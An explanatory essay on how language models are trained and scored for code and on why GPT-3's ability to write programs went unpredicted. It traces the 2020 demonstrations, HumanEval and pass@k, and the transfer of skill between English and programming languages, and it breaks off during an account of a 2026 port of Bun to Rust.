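# Why language models' ability to write code was not predicted, and how researchers detect and forecast sudden gains in ability

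## How language models are trained and how their coding is scored

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, that learns to predict how a text continues. In 2020 OpenAI trained a large one, GPT-3, mostly on text from the web, and its researchers found that it could write simple computer programs, though nobody had trained it to do that. People choose a model's data, size and training method, but they often cannot predict what it will be able to do. To understand why, readers need to know roughly how training works, what engineers measure during it, and how people judge whether a program written by a model is correct.

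### From random numbers to a working model

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or symbols. GPT-3's token set was inefficient at representing the runs of spaces in indented programs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes a later OpenAI model for code with added tokens for those runs, which reduced the number of tokens needed for the same programs by about 30%.

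The network computes a probability for every token that might come next, given the tokens so far. In training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that follows in a real text. It then adjusts the network's parameters, which are numbers that start out random, to make that token slightly more probable. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, supplied 60% of the training mix. The rest came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, two collections of books, and Wikipedia. The mix included no dedicated collection of source code.

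Engineers write the learning algorithm, but they do not enter rules of grammar or facts about the world. The finished network's abilities are "discovered, not designed", in the words of an explainer from CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University.

This first and broadest stage is called pre-training. Fine-tuning is further training of the same network on narrower material, such as medical questions or Python files. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning as using a small dataset and taking minutes to hours, compared with months for pre-training a large commercial model. That is typical, but fine-tuning can also use far more data. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT models on 100 billion tokens of code, a third as much text as was used to pre-train GPT-3.

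Recent training recipes have more stages and deliberately include code. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents the full training of six models. The pool of pre-training text includes a public collection of source code with nearly 1.8 trillion tokens, about six times as many as GPT-3's entire training run used. The team also had another model write 259 million programming exercises. Each stage of training starts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters, from the previous stage. The team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps so that it could go back if a run went wrong, and it released 380 of them. Researchers can now test the same model at many points in its training to see when an ability appears.

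After training, the model's parameters stay fixed, and the user supplies a prompt, which is a piece of text for the model to continue. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction. A one-shot prompt adds one worked example before the new case, and a few-shot prompt adds several (typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3). Brown and colleagues compared these prompts on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage. GPT-3 got 76% right without examples and 86% with them, but the same examples made the smallest model in the family worse by almost 20%. A score therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and a model may score badly only because the prompt was poor.

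### Training loss and scaling laws

While a model trains, engineers watch its loss. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T

Here T is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gives the correct token based on everything before it. Suppose a program contains the line `return a + b`, and after `return` the model gives `a` a probability of 0.5, then `+` a probability of 0.25, then `b` a probability of 0.8. The three negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss on these three tokens is their average, 0.77. A lower loss is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Some papers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the loss. Here it is about 2.15, meaning that the model was about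 as uncertain as if it were choosing between slightly more than two equally likely tokens.

Loss turns out to be remarkably orderly. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss on unseen text fell along a power law. For a model with N parameters and plenty of data, their fit was

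L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Because the exponent is so small, halving the loss takes roughly 9,000 times as many parameters under this formula. Similar formulas relate loss to the amount of data and to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run. Training compute is about six operations per parameter per token, or about 3 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3. The network's shape mattered far less than its size. Kaplan and colleagues found that varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly.

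A pure power law cannot hold forever, because it heads towards zero and real text always contains tokens that nobody could guess. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted more than 400 training runs with a formula that has a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. The second term is the loss added by having too small a network, and the third is the loss added by too little training. The letters other than N and D are constants estimated by the fit.

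The new fit changed the advice on how to use more compute. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and the data 1.8 times larger, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by the same factor, a little over three. Hoffmann's team tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, which had four times the parameters and was trained with the same compute on far less text.

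Scaling laws are less reliable than the word "law" suggests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats them as local empirical models, with slopes that differ from one regime to another. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Hoffmann formula becomes less accurate as the gap in compute widens between the models used to fit it and the model whose loss it predicts. Still, when Brown and colleagues extended the Kaplan trend by two orders of magnitude of compute, GPT-3's loss landed close to the line.

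The loss that fell close to the predicted line was an average over all the tokens in a broad sample of text. The formula predicts that one number from model size and data, and has no term for Python, arithmetic or French. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would lead to better performance on particular language tasks. Predicting a task score from loss is a separate problem, and researchers still disagree about how tractable it is. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes reliable prediction of task performance as an unsolved challenge. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Across 130 experiments, scores on several popular benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) rose predictably with training compute. But both papers start from tasks that someone had already decided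 to measure.

### Why code is scored by running it

Textual similarity to a reference solution is a poor measure of whether a program is correct, but for years researchers mostly scored machine-written programs that way. They often used BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences that comes from machine translation. For example, one task in HumanEval, the set of 164 hand-written Python problems that Chen and colleagues released in 2021, is to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list. Positions count from zero, so the list 5, 8, 7, 1 should give 12. A correct one-line solution contains the condition `i % 2 == 0`, which picks out the even positions. If that 0 is changed to a 1, the program still matches the correct one in every other character, but it returns 1. A five-line loop with different variable names could be correct and still share very little text with the one-line solution.

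When Chen and colleagues computed BLEU scores for their model's solutions, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped so much that incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones. They therefore ran each program against unit tests, which give a function an input and compare its output with the known answer. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has an average of 7.7 tests per problem. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub, the source of their training data, already held solutions to many published exercises. They ran the programs in a sealed-off environment because untrusted code can do damage.

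A program can pass every test and still be wrong, because seven or eight tests can easily miss a bug that shows up only on an unusual input. But human programmers accept each other's code on much the same evidence, and testing doesn't penalize a correct program for looking unfamiliar. Researchers have since begun using automatic checks in training as well. Van Duijn and colleagues describe methods in which a checker gives a reward of +1 or −1 depending, for instance, on whether the model's code compiles.

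There is one more complication. A model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so it may fail a problem on one attempt and solve it on the next. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues generated n = 200 attempts per problem, counted the number c that passed, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

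C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all failed. Dividing the second number by the first gives the probability that k attempts chosen at random all failed.

If 1 of 200 attempts at a problem succeeds, the ratio for k = 1 is 199/200, so pass@1 is 0.5%. For k = 100 the ratio simplifies to 100/200, so pass@100 is 50%. This matches the chance that a random half of the 200 programs includes the one that works.

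If a model's true success rate is 0.005, its chance of at least one success in 100 fresh attempts is 39%, since 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39. But one success in 200 attempts gives only an estimate of the true rate, and a model with a true rate of 0.005 will often have no successes in 200 attempts, or two, or three. Averaged over many repetitions of the 200 attempts, the formula of Chen and colleagues gives the correct 39%, while using the observed rate in the simpler expression gives about 33%.

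For example, one of the three problems that Chen and colleagues print had a success rate of 0.005 for their 12-billion-parameter model. Somebody who gave that model ten tries would have about a 5% chance of seeing it succeed, and would probably conclude that it could not do the task. However, pass@100 overstates how well a model performs in ordinary use, because it assumes that someone has tests that can identify a correct program among the 100 samples.

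### Three meanings of "unpredicted"

People who say GPT-3's ability to write code was unpredicted may mean that nobody trained the model for it, that nobody forecast it, or that nobody noticed it until after release. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

Whether a model was trained for an ability depends on both the aims and the data of its training run. Chen and colleagues write that GPT-3 "was not explicitly trained for code generation", so code generation was not an aim. Its training data could still have included code, because many web pages contain some.

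A forecast is a statement, made before the result is known, that a particular model will be able to do a particular task, preferably with a numerical estimate of how well. Training a model for an ability does not produce a forecast. A team that fine-tunes a model on Python expects it to get better at Python, but may have no idea whether it will solve 5% or 50% of a set of problems. Scaling laws do provide forecasts, but they predict a model's loss rather than its abilities.

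The last claim, that a trained model already has the ability but nobody has yet typed the prompt that would reveal it, concerns testing more than foresight. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argue that this is to be expected of systems that accept any text as input. They write that whole areas of competence can stay unknown until someone happens to ask, and that even a model's makers may be unaware of most of what it can do. To check a particular case, researchers can compare the date someone first saw the ability with the model's release date.

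One of these three claims can be true of an ability when the others are not. GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers although it had no special training in arithmetic, but Brown and colleagues tested for this and reported it in the paper that introduced the model, so it did not go unnoticed. Hardly any of the claims applies to the coding ability of the K2-Horizon models. The team deliberately put code into the data, chose the mixture using predicted benchmark scores for full-size training, and tested the models throughout. For GPT-3's coding, the first claim is fairly safe, and whether the other two hold depends on who tried what, and when.

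## How GPT-3's coding ability came to light

Researchers were working on program synthesis, the automatic writing of a program from a description of what it should do, long before large language models existed. Chen and colleagues cite papers on it from 1963 and 1971. By 2020 some researchers were applying language-modelling methods to code, but they trained specialist models such as CodeBERT and PyMT5 to do so.

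Engineers at GitHub who wanted a general code-writing tool did not think one was close. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, later built a coding assistant called Copilot on OpenAI's models and published its engineers' recollections (GitHub, 2023). One engineer, Albert Ziegler, remembers that about every six months someone in a meeting would ask whether to try general-purpose code generation, and the answer was always no because existing models could not do it. Ziegler was speaking three years later, on a company blog, and the answer was about the models of the time rather than the next one. But these engineers had a strong reason to follow the field, and GPT-3 changed their minds.

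### Earlier signs

For years before GPT-3, neural networks had produced text that looked like code. In 2015 Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, trained a small network to predict the source code of the Linux operating system one character at a time. Its output resembled C, the language of most of Linux, with indentation, comments and mostly matching brackets. But the output used variables it never defined, and Karpathy did not expect it to compile. Users also couldn't ask the network for a particular program, because it could only continue in the style of the text that came before.

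GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had already shown that a model could pick up a skill from data its makers had tried to remove. Brown and colleagues recount that OpenAI filtered GPT-2's training text to keep only English, but about ten megabytes of French slipped through, and the model could still translate between French and English to some extent. In Amodei and Midha's *Improving AI* (2023), a published conversation with an investor, Dario Amodei recalls that the translations were terrible, almost worse than looking up each word in a dictionary. Amodei, who was OpenAI's vice president for research when GPT-3 came out, says some people saw a bad translator, but he and his colleagues expected the ability to improve if they made the model larger.

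By the summer of 2019 programmers could also use TabNine, a commercial tool built on GPT-2 that suggested how to finish the code they were typing. *Fun with GPT-3*, a blog post from July 2020, reported that TabNine could complete whole lines. Its writer had used the tool for about a year and could no longer imagine working without it. Completing a line is much easier than writing a program, though. When Chen and colleagues later ran TabNine's largest free model on HumanEval, their set of 164 Python problems, it solved 2.6% of them on a single attempt.

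Before 2020, people already knew that a network could imitate code and that a model trained on code could save a programmer some typing. GPT-3 was new in that it could turn an English description into a short program that ran, despite having no special training on code.

### What OpenAI had seen by May 2020

Brown and colleagues published the GPT-3 paper at the end of May 2020. They tested the model on more than two dozen existing datasets for skills such as translation, reading comprehension, common sense and general knowledge. They also created tasks that were unlikely to have appeared in its training data, including ten kinds of arithmetic problem and five kinds of scrambled word. They had it correct grammar, solve analogies from a college entrance exam and write news articles, but none of the tasks involved writing a program.

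The paper does mention code once, in a list of beneficial uses of language models that begins with "code and writing auto-completion". This was not a bold suggestion, since TabNine was already on the market, and Brown and colleagues did not measure how well GPT-3 could complete code.

Yet about a week before the paper appeared, OpenAI had publicly demonstrated a model that wrote code from English instructions. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, showed the model during a talk by Microsoft's chief technology officer at Build, Microsoft's annual conference for developers. A columnist at VentureBeat (2020) thought the talk had largely gone unnoticed. He called the demonstration incredible but not very practical, and was more interested in a Microsoft tool that suggested completions. But the blogger dmm called the demonstration a breakthrough in coding tools in a note of 22 May, *OpenAI code generation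 breakthrough* (2020).

According to WIRED, OpenAI had fine-tuned the model shown at Build on code from GitHub, and it generated Python. Because this was not plain GPT-3, the demonstration is not evidence of what a model can learn from web text alone. It does help date the discovery, since Datamation reported at the time that Altman described a very large language model that could do "initially unexpected things", including generating code from a comment or a description.

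Chen and colleagues report that an early investigation of GPT-3 at OpenAI found it could generate simple programs from Python docstrings, which are short English descriptions, placed at the top of a function, of what the function does. They reasoned that if a model could do this without any training for it, a model fine-tuned on code might do very well, and there was plenty of public code to train on. They named the resulting model Codex and collected its training data in May 2020 from 54 million public repositories on GitHub. A repository is the folder of files that makes up a software project.

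People at OpenAI had seen GPT-3 write Python by May 2020 at the latest, and probably some weeks earlier, since they had a fine-tuned model ready to show at Build. This knowledge was not confined to a separate group, as 13 of the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors also co-wrote the Codex paper. Neither paper explains why the first one left out the ability. They may have noticed it too late to include it, or held it back for the second paper.

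### The demonstrations of July 2020

Fortune (2020) reported on 11 June that OpenAI was launching its first commercial product, an API that let other companies use its language models in their own software. A program sends the API a piece of text and gets back the model's continuation. At first only a few companies and researchers could use it. OpenAI then began inviting people from a waiting list, and they posted what they found on Twitter. That July, Dynamically Typed's *One month in, GPT-3-powered OpenAI API demos take the web by storm* collected the best of these experiments, many of which generated some kind of code.

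The demo that spread furthest was by Sharif Shameem, a programmer who was starting a company called Debuild. Users typed a description of a layout into a text box on a web page, and the page displayed it. Business Insider reported that when Shameem described Google's home page, listing the logo, the search box and two light grey buttons with their labels, the program produced a copy of that page.

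In *On Curiosity*, a conference talk, Shameem (2025) explained how it worked. He had tried the API after a friend told him excitedly that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence. The model had not been trained to follow instructions, so he could not simply ask it for a web page. Instead he wrote a few-shot prompt of descriptions with matching code and put the user's new description at the end, and the model wrote the code for it. The code was in JSX, a notation for describing the parts of a web page inside a JavaScript program, used with the popular React library.

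The rest was ordinary software that Shameem wrote himself. He put a JSX compiler in the browser so that the result appeared at once, and nobody had to copy the code into an editor and run it. The Google page was too long for GPT-3, which could handle only about 2,000 tokens at a time, so his program sent three prompts in parallel, each for one part of the page, and joined the answers. Viewers saw one sentence go in and a complete page come out, so they could easily credit the model with more than it had done.

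Business Insider also wrote that Shameem had trained GPT-3 on code from GitHub and Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. If he had done that for the layout generator, it would be much weaker evidence of what GPT-3 had learned by itself. Shameem said he used the base model and a few examples, and his account is more specific and probably right. Business Insider may have been describing later work on Debuild, or may have loosely called putting examples in a prompt "training".

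On 17 July Shameem announced that he had gone from layouts to a working React app. A programmer shared the tweet on a developers' forum and called it both amazing and frightening. One of Shameem's apps from this period was a toy bank account with buttons to add three dollars, take away five, or give all the money away. The app ran and looked right on the screen, but someone with a negative balance could wipe out the debt by pressing the last button. A unit test that started from a balance of minus two dollars would have caught the bug.

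Other people soon tried the same method on other kinds of code. *I build my ideas #8* (2020), a designer's newsletter, describes seeing Shameem's examples and deciding to try something similar with Figma, a program for designing app screens. That November, The New York Times' *Meet GPT-3. It Has Learned to Code (and Blog and Argue)* (2020) described how Jordan Singer, a product designer at the payments company Square, had done this by giving GPT-3 several descriptions of apps with the Figma code for each. The model then wrote code for new descriptions, which was sometimes flawed but usually worked after a tweak or two.

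### What Amodei said about the surprise

The New York Times reported that the coding had surprised even GPT-3's designers. It also quoted Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that GPT-3 showed a capability "that no one thought possible". He was referring not to coding but to how anyone could get useful behaviour out of the model by giving it a few examples.

Amodei spoke more directly about code at a conference in February 2023, after he had left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, another AI company. The Washington Post reported his remarks in De Vynck, Lerman and Tiku's *Microsoft's AI chatbot is going off the rails* (2023), which The Day, a Connecticut newspaper, also ran as *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*. Amodei said that while OpenAI was training GPT-3, it found abilities it had not anticipated, such as speaking Italian and coding in Python, and that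 it learned only after the release, from a user's tweet, that the model could also make websites in JavaScript.

The report does not name the user. Shameem is the obvious candidate, and he says OpenAI researchers told him they had not known GPT-3 could produce working React components the way it did in his demonstrations. But Dynamically Typed lists another programmer, Harley Turan, who was also generating React components at the time.

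In his later conversation with Midha, Amodei said the model's Python had impressed him because conventional wisdom held that language models could not reason at all. The programs were very simple, and the model could have memorized much of what was in them, but in a new situation it could also write something that existed nowhere on GitHub. He was convinced that the ability would eventually grow with more code and a larger model, because OpenAI had done so little to produce it. Nobody had selected code for the training data, and only a small part of the scraped text was Python.

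Amodei was recalling events from about three years earlier, and by then he ran a company whose prospects depended on larger models gaining new abilities. But his account agrees with evidence from 2020 and 2021. According to Datamation, Altman called the ability unexpected in May 2020, and Chen and colleagues describe its discovery similarly. The division Amodei draws also fits the dates. OpenAI was already collecting Python files in May, while the first web pages that drew wide attention came from outsiders in July.

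At the same conference, Amodei said that "you have to deploy it to a million people" before you find out some of the things a model can do. He worried that a company could build a model that was very good at cyberattacks and not know it. The worry is reasonable, but the JavaScript case doesn't show that discovery takes a million users. In July 2020 OpenAI had given access to only a limited group of testers, and one of them built a working demonstration about five weeks after the launch, using a few examples of JSX. Somebody at OpenAI could have found the same ability in an afternoon if they had thought to ask for a web page. Other abilities may be far harder to find, and a million users might be a fair estimate for those.

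### Why GPT-3 scored zero on HumanEval

In the abstract of their 2021 paper, Chen and colleagues reported that GPT-3 scored 0% on the HumanEval coding test. Yet many programs written by GPT-3 had circulated online a year earlier. Both facts are true because of how the test worked.

For each HumanEval problem, the model receives the first line of a Python function, which gives its name and inputs, and a docstring that describes what the function should do, often with an example or two of the correct output. The model must write the rest. Chen and colleagues compare some of the problems to simple programming interview questions. One of the easiest is to add 1 to every number in a list, so that 1, 2, 3 becomes 2, 3, 4, which takes a single line of code. The largest Codex model, with 12 billion parameters, gets this right on 90% of its attempts.

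That model solved 28.8% of the 164 problems with one attempt each. When it made 100 attempts at each problem, at least one was correct for 70.2% of them. Codex-S, a second version further fine-tuned on correct, self-contained functions much like those in the test, reached 37.7% and 77.5%. Chen and colleagues also picked one of the 100 Codex-S programs for each problem by highest average probability per token, without using the tests, and that program was correct for 44.5% of the problems.

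The comparison with GPT-3 is less direct than the summary suggests, because "GPT-3" there means the family of models. The largest one Chen and colleagues report a result for has 12 billion parameters, while the GPT-3 that people used through the API had 175 billion. That difference could matter a great deal. In the arithmetic tests of Brown and colleagues, the second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit additions right only about half the time, while the full GPT-3 got all of them right. The full model might have solved some HumanEval problems, but the paper gives no score for it.

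The public demonstrations were also easier to pass than HumanEval. Shameem and Singer gave the model several examples of the kind of code they wanted, whereas HumanEval prompts include no other solved problem for it to imitate. A person looking at a web page will accept many different versions of it and may not notice a button that does the wrong thing, but a HumanEval function fails if it returns one wrong value in any of its tests. People also chose which results to post on Twitter and didn't have to report how many attempts had failed.

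These differences don't fully explain what OpenAI's own researchers saw, because they had also been giving GPT-3 docstrings, the format HumanEval uses. Most likely they were using the full model, asking for simpler programs, or both. GitHub's first experiments show how much the choice of problems matters. Its engineers collected small programming problems from colleagues and tried them on a model from OpenAI, which solved about half. GitHub does not say which version this was, so it may already have been trained on code. But the engineers later stopped using these problems because the models had come to solve more than 90% of them.

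The rise from 0% to 28.8% is much better evidence of how much a model can learn from a large amount of Python than of what GPT-3 could already do. Chen and colleagues expected that starting from a GPT model, which had already been trained on English text, would give a better result than training on code from random parameters, but it only made training faster. They suggest that this was because the code dataset, 159 gigabytes of Python, was so large. Results from GPT-J, an openly available model from another group with 6 billion parameters, also point to the importance of data. GPT-J's training text included some code from GitHub, and it solved 11.4% of the problems, while GPT models twice its size solved none.

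### In what sense nobody predicted it

The claim that nobody trained GPT-3 to write code holds up well, and Amodei's remark that no work had gone into it adds support.

OpenAI's researchers discovered for themselves that GPT-3 could write Python, and they were already building on this ability before the GPT-3 paper came out. They learned from a customer that it could also write websites in JavaScript, which apparently nobody had noticed until after the release. To the public, the two abilities looked like a single discovery in July 2020, because the GPT-3 paper had no programming test and few people had paid attention to the demonstration at Build.

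It is harder to say whether anyone forecast the ability. None of the participants mentions a numerical prediction, made in advance, of whether GPT-3 would be able to write working programs. The regular "no" in GitHub's meetings was about models that already existed. Brown and colleagues listed code completion among the uses of language models, but did not say how good GPT-3 would be at it. Amodei came closest to predicting the ability. After GPT-2's bad French, he correctly expected larger models to get better at skills that nobody had trained them for, but he did not have Python in mind and was surprised when it appeared.

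## How models learned many programming languages from web text

GPT-3 could write code because the web pages it trained on contained some. For years programmers had been posting tutorials, documentation and answers to each other's questions online. A web scrape big enough to teach a model English also included a good deal of this material.

Suppose a tutorial has the sentence "This function adds 1 to every number in a list", with the line `return [x + 1 for x in numbers]` underneath. During training, the model gives a probability to each token of that line. Without using the English sentence, it might give the `+` a probability of 0.2, because many tokens could plausibly follow the first `x`. Using the sentence might raise that probability to 0.9, which cuts the loss on that token from 1.61 to 0.11. Training therefore favours parameters that link descriptions to code, across a huge number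 of pages with different descriptions. When a user later types a description, a program that fits it is a likely continuation.

Models also learn to link English with code from program files, because programmers write English in their docstrings, comments and function names. The same process applies to languages other than Python, since people ask for help with every language they get stuck in and often post the same small algorithm in several languages.

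In his conversation with Midha, Amodei estimated that "maybe 0.1% to 1%" of the data OpenAI had scraped was Python. If that share held for all 300 billion tokens of GPT-3's training run, the model trained on between 0.3 and 3 billion tokens of Python, compared with the 100 billion that Codex later trained on.

### A data set with the code taken out

Other engineers removed code from the same kind of scrape. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) introduced a Google language model, T5, and its data set, C4. C4 contains about 750 gigabytes of English text from one month of Common Crawl, which also supplied most of GPT-3's text.

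Raffel and colleagues considered source code unlikely to help with any of their tasks, which included translation, summarizing and answering questions. They removed every page that contained a curly bracket, a character common in programming languages but absent from natural text. They also removed every line containing the word "Javascript", but did so to get rid of notices telling visitors to turn JavaScript on.

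Python uses few curly brackets, so many pages of Python would have passed that filter. But C4 also removed every line that didn't end in a full stop, an exclamation mark, a question mark or a closing quotation mark. This rule would have removed the line `return [x + 1 for x in numbers]`, which ends in a square bracket, but kept the sentence explaining it. It probably removed most of the Python that the curly-bracket filter missed.

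The T5 paper has no programming test, so it doesn't show how well T5 could program. T5's training dataset, C4, is better evidence of what people expected, because a strong research team noticed code in the web text seven months before the GPT-3 paper and treated it as clutter.

### How much difference the code made

The Pile is a mixed collection of text, about 8% of which is code from GitHub. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, trained GPT-J and a smaller model, GPT-Neo, on it. When Chen and colleagues tested GPT-Neo on HumanEval, it solved 6.4% of the problems with one attempt each and 21.3% within 100 attempts. GPT-J solved about 11% with one attempt and 27.7% within 100. By comparison, OpenAI's GPT models of similar size scored near zero on both measures.

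The Pile and GPT-3's training data differ in more than their share of code, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of code. OpenAI's Codex models allow a better comparison because they have the same basic design as GPT-3. The Codex model with 300 million parameters solved 13.2% of the problems after training on Python, while the GPT model with 12 billion parameters, 40 times as many, solved none.

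These results suggest that code in the training data matters far more than model size, at least for models up to about 12 billion parameters. But they don't explain why the full-size GPT-3 could write simple programs even though it had seen far less Python than Codex.

### What ordinary English contributed

Models learned many programming languages from web text partly because learning English makes it easier to learn Python. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021). They trained networks of many sizes in three ways: on Python only, on ordinary text and then Python, and on an equal mix of text and non-Python code and then Python. They measured each network's loss on Python files it had not seen, then calculated how much extra Python a network of the same size, starting from random parameters, would have needed to do as well.

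They call this extra amount the effective data transferred, D_T. For networks that started with ordinary text, it followed the formula

D_T = 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

D_F is the number of characters of Python used in fine-tuning and N is the number of parameters. In one of their examples, a network with 40 million parameters saw text first and then 300,000 characters of Python. It did as well as a network trained from scratch on roughly 1,000 times as much Python. (The fitted formula gives nearer 500 times.)

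With these two exponents, ten times the parameters make D_T about 2.4 times larger, so a larger network gets more Python skill out of the same English. But doubling the real Python raises D_T by only 13%, so the head start from English matters less as the amount of real Python grows.

This helps explain why starting from a GPT model did not make Codex any better in the end. Its Python files held well over 100 billion characters. Under the formula, training a model with 12 billion parameters on English first was equivalent to adding about 13 billion characters of Python, or roughly a tenth. That much extra data would barely change the loss. Hernandez and colleagues fitted the formula only where Python was scarce, so this estimate is an extrapolation, and if anything it is probably too high. When they gave their smaller networks plenty of Python, starting from English made the results slightly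 worse. They call this ossification and compare it to a bad starting point that the network has trouble leaving. They did not test whether it happens in large models.

English seems to have helped the networks predict Python, even though the "ordinary text" must also have contained some Python, because it came from much the same sources as GPT-3's. Before any fine-tuning, the larger networks predicted Python about as well as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. To test whether stray Python explained this, Hernandez and colleagues mixed in another 0.3%. The effective amount increased by a factor of 4.5, whereas it should only have doubled if stray Python had been the full explanation.

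They conclude that most of the original effect was transfer from English. If English multiplies the value of every character of Python by the same factor, their numbers imply a factor of 3.5 and a true Python share of just under 0.1% of the text. This share is close to the bottom of Amodei's range, though the two data sets differed and the factor is unlikely to be constant.

Hernandez and colleagues also extended the formula to a model the size of GPT-3 with no fine-tuning. They estimated that its text training was worth about 370 million characters of Python, and that 300 characters of examples would multiply this by 2.8. If that is right, it helps explain why the few-shot prompts of July 2020 worked so well. They call the estimate speculative because they extrapolated two orders of magnitude beyond their largest model and treated examples in a prompt as if they were training data. The estimate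 also concerns loss, which nobody knew how to convert into a number of working programs.

### Languages with more and less data

HumanEval tests only Python, and for a while so did most other tests of this kind. Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2022), in *MultiPL-E*, converted HumanEval and a second set of Python problems into 18 other programming languages. They needed to translate only the function's first line, the types of its inputs, the description and the tests. The model writes the program itself, so they avoided the harder task of translating complete programs automatically. A converter of about 200 lines was enough for each language. They also adapted the wording of the descriptions. Where the Python description specifies True or False, the Perl one specifies 1 or an empty string, because Perl traditionally has no separate true and false values.

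By then OpenAI had a newer Codex model, trained on several languages. It solved 45.9% of the Python problems in one attempt, up from 28.8% for the 2021 version. It did slightly better in JavaScript than in Python, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. OpenAI had not published the model's training data, so Cassano and colleagues used each language's share of GitHub activity to roughly estimate how much of the data was in that language.

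| Language | Share of GitHub activity | Problems Codex solved on one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 14.3% | 48% |
| TypeScript | 9.1% | over 40% |
| Go | 7.9% | under 40% |
| C# | 3.1% | under 40% |
| Rust | 1.1% | over 40% |
| Lua | 0.2% | over 40% |
| R | 0.05% | under 40% |

Codex did better on average in the most popular languages, but a language's popularity did not reliably predict how well Codex did in it. Codex did better in Lua, a small scripting language, than in Go, although Lua had about one fortieth of Go's activity. Similarity to a better-known language may help. CodeGen, a model from another group, did almost as well in TypeScript as in JavaScript, although its final stage of training included only JavaScript. TypeScript is JavaScript with type labels added, so this is an especially easy case of transfer. In Ruby, which was also missing from that stage, CodeGen solved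 almost no problems.

When asked to write Racket, a niche language used mostly in teaching and research, Codex often wrote Markdown instead. Racket files start with the line `#lang racket`, and in Markdown, a format for plain documents, a line starting with # is a heading. Cassano and colleagues suspect that Codex made this mistake because its training data contained little Racket.

Some of these gaps come from the prompts. When Cassano and colleagues changed only the style of the comments, Codex's score in Racket rose by 1.9 points and its score in PHP fell by 3.1. In Perl, removing one line that named the function's inputs lowered the score by 8 points. A low score in a rare language can therefore be partly due to the lack of a good prompt.

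Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested transfer between programming languages directly in *Scaling Laws for Code*, using more than 1,000 training runs on seven languages. They fitted a separate scaling law for each language and found that Python gained most from bigger models and more data, while Rust levelled off sooner.

To see how programming languages affect each other, researchers trained one set of models on 64 billion tokens of a single language, repeated so that the models saw them twice. They trained another set on the same tokens once, plus 64 billion tokens of a second language. Java gained most from a second language. Adding C#, which has very similar syntax, gave a loss on Java about 20% lower than repeating the Java data did. Python was the exception, since five of the six languages paired with it made its results slightly worse and only Java gave a small gain.

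The comparison is with repeated data, so it doesn't mean that C# is better for a Java model than new Java code would be. Hernandez and colleagues had found that code in other languages is a weak substitute for code in the target language. They estimated that pretraining helped a GPT-3-sized model as much as 370 million characters of Python would, rising to 4.1 billion when half of the pretraining data was code in languages such as C, Java and JavaScript. They had expected a bigger gain, and 4.1 billion characters is a small fraction of the Python Codex was trained on.

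Yang and colleagues also placed each program next to its translation in the training data, always with Python as one of the pair. The models then got better at translating even between languages that were never paired in the data, such as Java and Go. When writing new programs, their 7-billion-parameter model improved in Java, from 14.6% to 32.3% on MultiPL-E, but got worse in Python, from 34.2% to 26.2%.

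None of their seven languages is rare, and they say that languages such as SQL and assembly remain untested. The transfer formula suggests that rare languages should benefit most from the rest of a model's training data, since transfer matters most where data is scarce. That prediction fits Lua but not Racket.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

*How good is Codex?*, an early hands-on test from iter.ca, found that the first Codex struggled to write Rust code that passed the borrow checker. This part of the Rust compiler rejects programs that might use memory after releasing it.

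In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's model Claude to port Bun, a popular tool he created for running JavaScript, to Rust. He had written Bun in Zig, a much less common language. It had about 535,000 lines of Zig, and the port took 11 days. In an account published in July (Bun, 2026), Sumner discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and employs its team, and that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

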